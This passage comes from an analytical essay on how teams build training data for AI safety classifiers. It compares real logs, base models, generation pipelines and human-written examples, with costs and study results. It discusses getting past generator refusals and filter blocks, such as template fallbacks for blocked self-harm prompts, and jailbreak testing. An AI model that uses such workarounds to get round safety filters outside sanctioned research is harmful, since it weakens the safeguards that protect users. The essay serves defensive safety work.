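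Nobody outside Billennium can examine *Baszta* in the same way. The company withholds the trained models and the dataset because some of the dataset's sources are gated or sensitive. It offers code for training, evaluation and calibration on request, but doesn't mention the prompt generator. That omission matters for the self-harm set because a template program with fixed word lists and a fixed random seed would let others reproduce every prompt exactly, while code that calls GPT-5 would show only how the team requested the prompts.

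Full release also has a drawback, because public test examples can end up in training data. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public set of hand-labeled Polish texts for testing safety classifiers. The company Billennium found 899 of the 900 texts in its own classifier's training data. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.997 at separating safe from unsafe texts on that benchmark, but Billennium correctly attributed the score to memorization and excluded it from its results.

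It found the overlap by comparing texts while ignoring capitalization and spacing. The same check found no exact copies of the 520 Gadzi Język prompts in the training data, but the team had written its synthetic prompts to imitate the style of that test, so the results may still overstate the classifier's performance.

### What to document

Johansson and colleagues advise teams to write down, before generating any data, why existing data is insufficient, what the new data is for, and how they will store and evaluate it. A stated purpose makes it easier to notice when someone later wants to use the data for something else. They also recommend recording where synthetic data came from and which further examples were generated from it. Without that record, models may keep generating data from other models' output until the dataset no longer resembles real data.

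For adversarial data, a useful record would also include:

- the generator's exact version, the provider's terms on that date and any special permission
- the purpose that the team gave the model, and whether any stage concealed it
- the number of requests, refusals, filter blocks, diluted outputs and accepted examples in each category
- the method used after a refusal or block
- the source of each label, and the results of human checks
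- the overlap with public test sets, and the kinds of harm that are missing
- the people who can obtain the data, and the reason for any restriction

The counts need to cover each category separately, because an overall yield could hide that a filter stopped nearly all the self-harm requests while the crime requests went through.

Billennium records more of this than its release policy might suggest. It gives the number of blocked requests, describes the fallback and reports its accidental use of PL-Guard. But its account of the synthetic prompts is inconsistent. In the main text, the company attributes the sexual prompts to GPT-5 and mentions removing refusals, but in an appendix it attributes the same prompts to templates. It also reports 340 new crime prompts but only 286 synthetic crime examples in the final training data.

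These differences may come from changes between versions or from removing duplicates, but a reader can't tell without the data. The first difference matters because it leaves unclear whether GPT-5 or a template program wrote the 171 most sensitive prompts. A dataset column naming each example's generator would settle this, and Billennium could publish that column's totals without releasing any prompts.

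## What each method costs, and how they combine

No published study seems to have compared all four methods on one test, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments. The table gives the usual pattern for each method. "Set-up" means the work a team does before it has any examples.

| Method | Main strength in quality | Typical failure | Main objection | Set-up effort | Effort per example |
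|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Real wording, context and intent | Rare and new harms are missing, and selection software overlooks cases | People may not have agreed to this use of their words | High, for access, privacy and selection | Moderate, but high for rare harms |
| Base and older models | Variety | Text drifts off task, has no reliable label and differs from the target's own | The license may limit the use, or someone has removed the safety training | Low | High, because few drafts are usable and someone must label each one |
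| Pipelines with several stages | Planned coverage of a policy | Artificial style, and diluted drafts that pass the filters | The stages can hide the purpose | High | Low |
| Human examples expanded by models | New ideas and considered labels | Variations repeat a few ideas, and reviewers tire or follow the model | The provider's terms may forbid the expansion, and people must read harmful text | Low to moderate | High |

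### When a pipeline saves time

A simple formula shows how set-up and checking add up:

T = F + n·m/y

T is the total time, F the set-up time, n the number of valid examples needed, m the time a person spends on each candidate, and y the yield. Dividing by y accounts for the time people spend on candidates they reject.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose human writing takes 10 hours to set up and 6 minutes per candidate, and half the candidates are valid. A pipeline takes 120 hours to set up and 1 minute of checking per candidate, with a yield of 30%. For 2,000 examples:

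- Human writing: 10 hours + 2,000 × 6/0.5 minutes = 410 hours
- Pipeline: 120 hours + 2,000 × 1/0.3 minutes = about 231 hours

The two methods break even near 760 examples. Below that number, the pipeline never earns back its set-up time.

The result is sensitive to yield. If only 10% of the pipeline's candidates are valid, 2,000 examples take about 453 hours and the break-even point rises to 3,300. If the yield is below about 8%, the pipeline is slower no matter how many examples are needed, because people spend more than 12 minutes rejecting bad text for every good example. The base model that wrote Ericsson's troubleshooting questions had a yield of 3.4%, so if people had spent a minute checking each draft, they would have spent 29 minutes per usable question.

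Bartolo and colleagues measured something close to m/y in their question-answering study. Adversarial writers needed a median of 4,863 seconds (81 minutes) for each valid question that fooled the model when they worked without an assistant, and 668 seconds (11 minutes) in the best assisted setting. At those rates, 2,000 such questions would take about 2,700 hours without an assistant and 370 hours with one. But the assistant in the best setting was trained on an existing collection of adversarial questions, which a team starting on a new kind of harm would not have. The figures also exclude the time of the three people who checked each question.

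Checking can account for most of the cost even when it is automated. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated about 105,000 conversations, each ending in two answers, and had a second model judge which answer was better. The writing cost about $16 and the judging cost $1,053, because they asked for 32 judgments per pair. The total was about one cent per finished example.

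The estimate of $1.30 per human example comes from a 2022 red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. It is therefore a reasonable price for attacks on a chatbot by ordinary people, but much too low for attacks by chemists or clinicians.

### What each source adds to a mixture

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison of data sources. It trained an open guard model on 86,759 items, about 87% of them synthetic, then removed one source at a time, retrained the model and ran the same tests. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

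| Source removed | Harmful requests, public tests | Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes, own test | Harmful answers, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 85.5 | 82.4 |
| Synthetic jailbreaks and look-alikes | 84.6 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Synthetic direct requests | 83.6 | 85.7 | 81.3 |
| Real users' requests | 83.9 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| Requests written by annotators | 84.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 |

Each data source mattered most for a different detection task. Removing the synthetic jailbreaks hurt jailbreak detection, as expected. Removing the annotators' requests hurt the detection of harmful answers most, which is odd because that source contains no answers. Differences of a point or so may be noise.

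Only 1,888 of the items, about 2%, were requests from real users. Removing them lowered the score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which uses real chatbot requests, but by only 0.2 points on WildGuard's own test of harmful requests, which the team built from synthetic data. Anyone using only the WildGuard test would have concluded that the real requests barely helped.

Synthetic data can matter just as much when a company has its own rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without synthetic data, the F1 of a guard model from the games company Roblox fell from 79.6% to 20.3% on a benchmark built around Roblox's detailed policy. Much of that drop probably reflects rules that the public datasets never covered. But F1 also fell from 70.3% to 49.2% on OpenAI's moderation set, so the synthetic data helped with more than Roblox's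 own rules.

### Whether to split the budget

The evidence on mixing human and synthetic data seems to conflict. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small models to give helpful answers and write summaries. With a $13,000 budget, they tried spending 95% to 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The mixtures almost always scored lower on average than the better of the two sources alone. One Llama model's summaries beat a reference summary in 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on any of the mixtures, compared with 59% after training on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone.

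Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that mixing human and generated examples worked well for fact-checking and question answering. They kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human examples with generated ones. Performance usually fell only slightly until 90% of the human examples had been replaced, then fell much more over the last 10%. In training sets of 5,000, including as few as 125 human examples reliably gave better results than including none.

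The two experiments mixed the data very differently. In the helpfulness task, synthetic examples were about 130 times cheaper than human ones, so they outnumbered human examples in every mixture, even when only 1% of the money went to them. For summaries, where the price gap was smaller, Banerjee and colleagues tested only one mixture, which was about 60% human. They also compared the mixtures with the best synthetic result at any budget, which is a hard standard to beat. A model judged their results, while Ashok and May tested on human-written examples.

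A safety team that tests on real cases is in a situation closer to the second experiment, and the WildGuard result is consistent with that experiment's finding, although neither mixing study used harmful text. The sensible plan is to generate most of the data and add a few hundred human-written or real examples chosen to cover what the generated ones lack. There is little reason to split the budget by percentage instead.

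Whether those human examples are worth their price depends on the task. On one of Ashok and May's datasets, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding more than 17,000 generated ones, or about 85 for each human example. On another, a typical estimate was only 237 generated examples for the same 200. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, a human example cost about 127 times as much as a generated one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries. At those prices, paying people to write examples for the second dataset would have been a waste of money.

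Human data isn't always good either. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tried was based on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. Training on it made all three models worse.

### Using several generators

A team can also mix generators, which is much cheaper than hiring people. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models on answers to general questions. The answers came from a single Llama model, several models of similar size, or people.

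Models trained on several sources predicted human-written text better than those trained on one, and their output was more varied. The generated answers still had a less varied vocabulary than the human ones, scoring 79.6 against 89.2 on a 100-point scale. So using several generators reduces the sameness of synthetic text but doesn't eliminate it.

The effects on safety were less predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the trained models harmful questions with jailbreaks and counted the answers that were both harmful and well written. Among four versions of the smaller model, the one trained on a single source produced 36.3% of these answers, compared with an equal share of 25%. For the larger model, training on several sources became more dangerous as the generators got bigger. They suggest that answers from several large models may give the trained model conflicting signals about what to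 refuse.

That explanation is speculative. The generators also differed in style and safety training, so we can't attribute the effects to diversity itself. Another Llama model judged harm. The study also trained chat models on ordinary questions, which is a different task from training a guard model on harmful ones. I think the study supports using several generators for variety and retesting the safety of any chat model trained on their output.

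### Which methods complement each other

Methods combine well when one supplies what the other lacks. Real data has natural wording but few examples of rare harms. A generation pipeline can cover every category in a policy, but its text tends to be too neat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, combines the two by basing the style of every generated prompt, harmful or harmless, on real prompts and prompts from public benchmarks, so that a classifier can't use artificial phrasing to guess the label. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) similarly uses human-labeled examples for realistic images and synthetic ones for rare harms and attacks.

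Base models also combine well with human reviewers, who can label the varied text the models generate. The amount of harmful text the reviewers can read limits this approach.

Adding sources helps much less when they share a fault. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled WildGuard's real requests and also selected the conversations that supplied WildGuard's jailbreak tactics. A kind of attack the classifier overlooks could therefore be missing from both sources. The risk is considerable, because in Rao and colleagues' own tests the classifier had an F1 of only 25.4% on ToxicChat.

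A shared filter can do the same damage to answers. Rashid and colleagues ran their self-harm queries and the models' answers through three guard models, which labeled between 0.56% and 4.21% of the pairs unsafe. The study's main rater had labeled about 16.5% of the answers harmful or risky. The rater makes mistakes too, but if it was roughly right, a team using one of these guards to select harmful answers would keep at most about a quarter of them. The team would lose the same subtle cases whether the answers came from a base model, a pipeline or a person.

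*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data came from 74 open models, each of which wrote risky examples alongside similar harmless ones. Using many generators should dilute the habits of any single one, but it doesn't correct the errors of a filter that all their drafts have to pass. Using different kinds of filter and having people review some of the rejected drafts would help more.

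### Whether any method is clean

All four methods can get a team past refusals, but each creates a different problem. Real data needs labeling, so someone has to find the harmful cases among millions of harmless ones. With base models the difficulty is controlling the output, and with pipelines it is making the output realistic. Human writing is labor-intensive, and reading and inventing abuse is a strain on the people who do it.

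Combining methods reduces these problems but brings some of them back. For example, HaloGuard's real prompts make its generated text more natural but create a risk of overlap with public benchmarks. HaloGuard therefore uses only the benchmarks' training portions and keeps anything derived from them out of the final test set.

The best counterexample is a developer that has a helpful-only model, pays experts to review the data and never releases it. It has few refusals to work around and needs no other company's permission. It can generate answers with a model closely related to the one it wants to protect, and keeping the data private limits the harm the data could do. Sharma and colleagues built their chemical-weapons classifier in much this way, and it stopped more than 95% of automated jailbreaks while adding little to the refusal rate.

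That nearly solves the problem for a developer guarding its own product against harms its experts understand. Some faults remain, such as the classifier's trouble with advanced science questions, but the developer can find them and correct them in the next round.

The solution is much less clean for other harms. Chemistry experts can say what a dangerous answer contains, but they may not know how teenagers in another country threaten each other. Lies written on request may also be a poor substitute for a model's own deception. And if the developer keeps the data private, outsiders have to trust its account of the data's quality. So only a few companies have a clean method, and only for some of their problems.

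### Three teams

A developer should start with the pipeline, because it needs a lot of data and can reuse the set-up work for many versions. The developer should write the harmless categories as carefully as the harmful ones, and have experts concentrate on borderline cases. Its own logs are most valuable as a test set, provided users have agreed to that use. It should avoid filtering the new data with the guard model it is trying to improve. Sharing the counts of refusals and rejected drafts, or letting outside reviewers inspect a sample, would answer part of the objection about trust.

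An outside academic group usually needs fewer examples and has to publish enough for others to check its work. By the illustrative figures above, 500 examples would take 110 hours to write by hand and 148 hours with a pipeline, so the group should write them by hand. For 5,000 examples, the pipeline would take about 398 hours and writing by hand 1,010.

If the group does need a generator, it should choose an open-weight model so that others can repeat the work. Before generating anything, it should set aside a few hundred real examples for testing. It should offer the harmful part of the dataset under gated access.

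A small company working in a less-resourced language has little public data to start from, and models write that language less well. The most useful precedent comes from Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a guard model for the government from 26,207 texts, about 78% of them comments from local forums. The model's average F1 was 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, 45.3% on public English datasets alone, and 81.5% on both. Some public datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30% in trials, so the team left them out.

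Translation was a poor substitute for local text. When the team had GPT-4o mini translate toxic comments into Malay and Tamil, the translations made the classifier worse. After reading them, the researchers suspected that the model had diluted the comments by losing either the toxicity or the context. The German hate-speech project had more success with translations, but its annotators checked each one.

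Generated examples worked better when they stayed close to the local material. Tan and colleagues had a model rewrite forum comments as requests to a chatbot, which gave them 2,098 more training examples in a style the forums lacked. To choose models for labeling, they compared six models with six human annotators and used the three that agreed most with the annotators. The classifier is tiny and retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so a small company could correct it often. But it depends on OpenAI's text-embedding model, which turns each text into numbers, and a change to that model could force the company to retrain and retest the classifier.

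Local forums won't have examples of every harm, because people rarely post requests for help with a crime there. Native speakers can write the missing examples, or supply phrases for templates like the ones the Polish team used when a filter blocked its self-harm prompts. They are also most likely to notice where the classifier fails. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% on one benchmark in mixed local English but only 66.6% on the Tamil version, and the team concluded that it needed better Tamil data.
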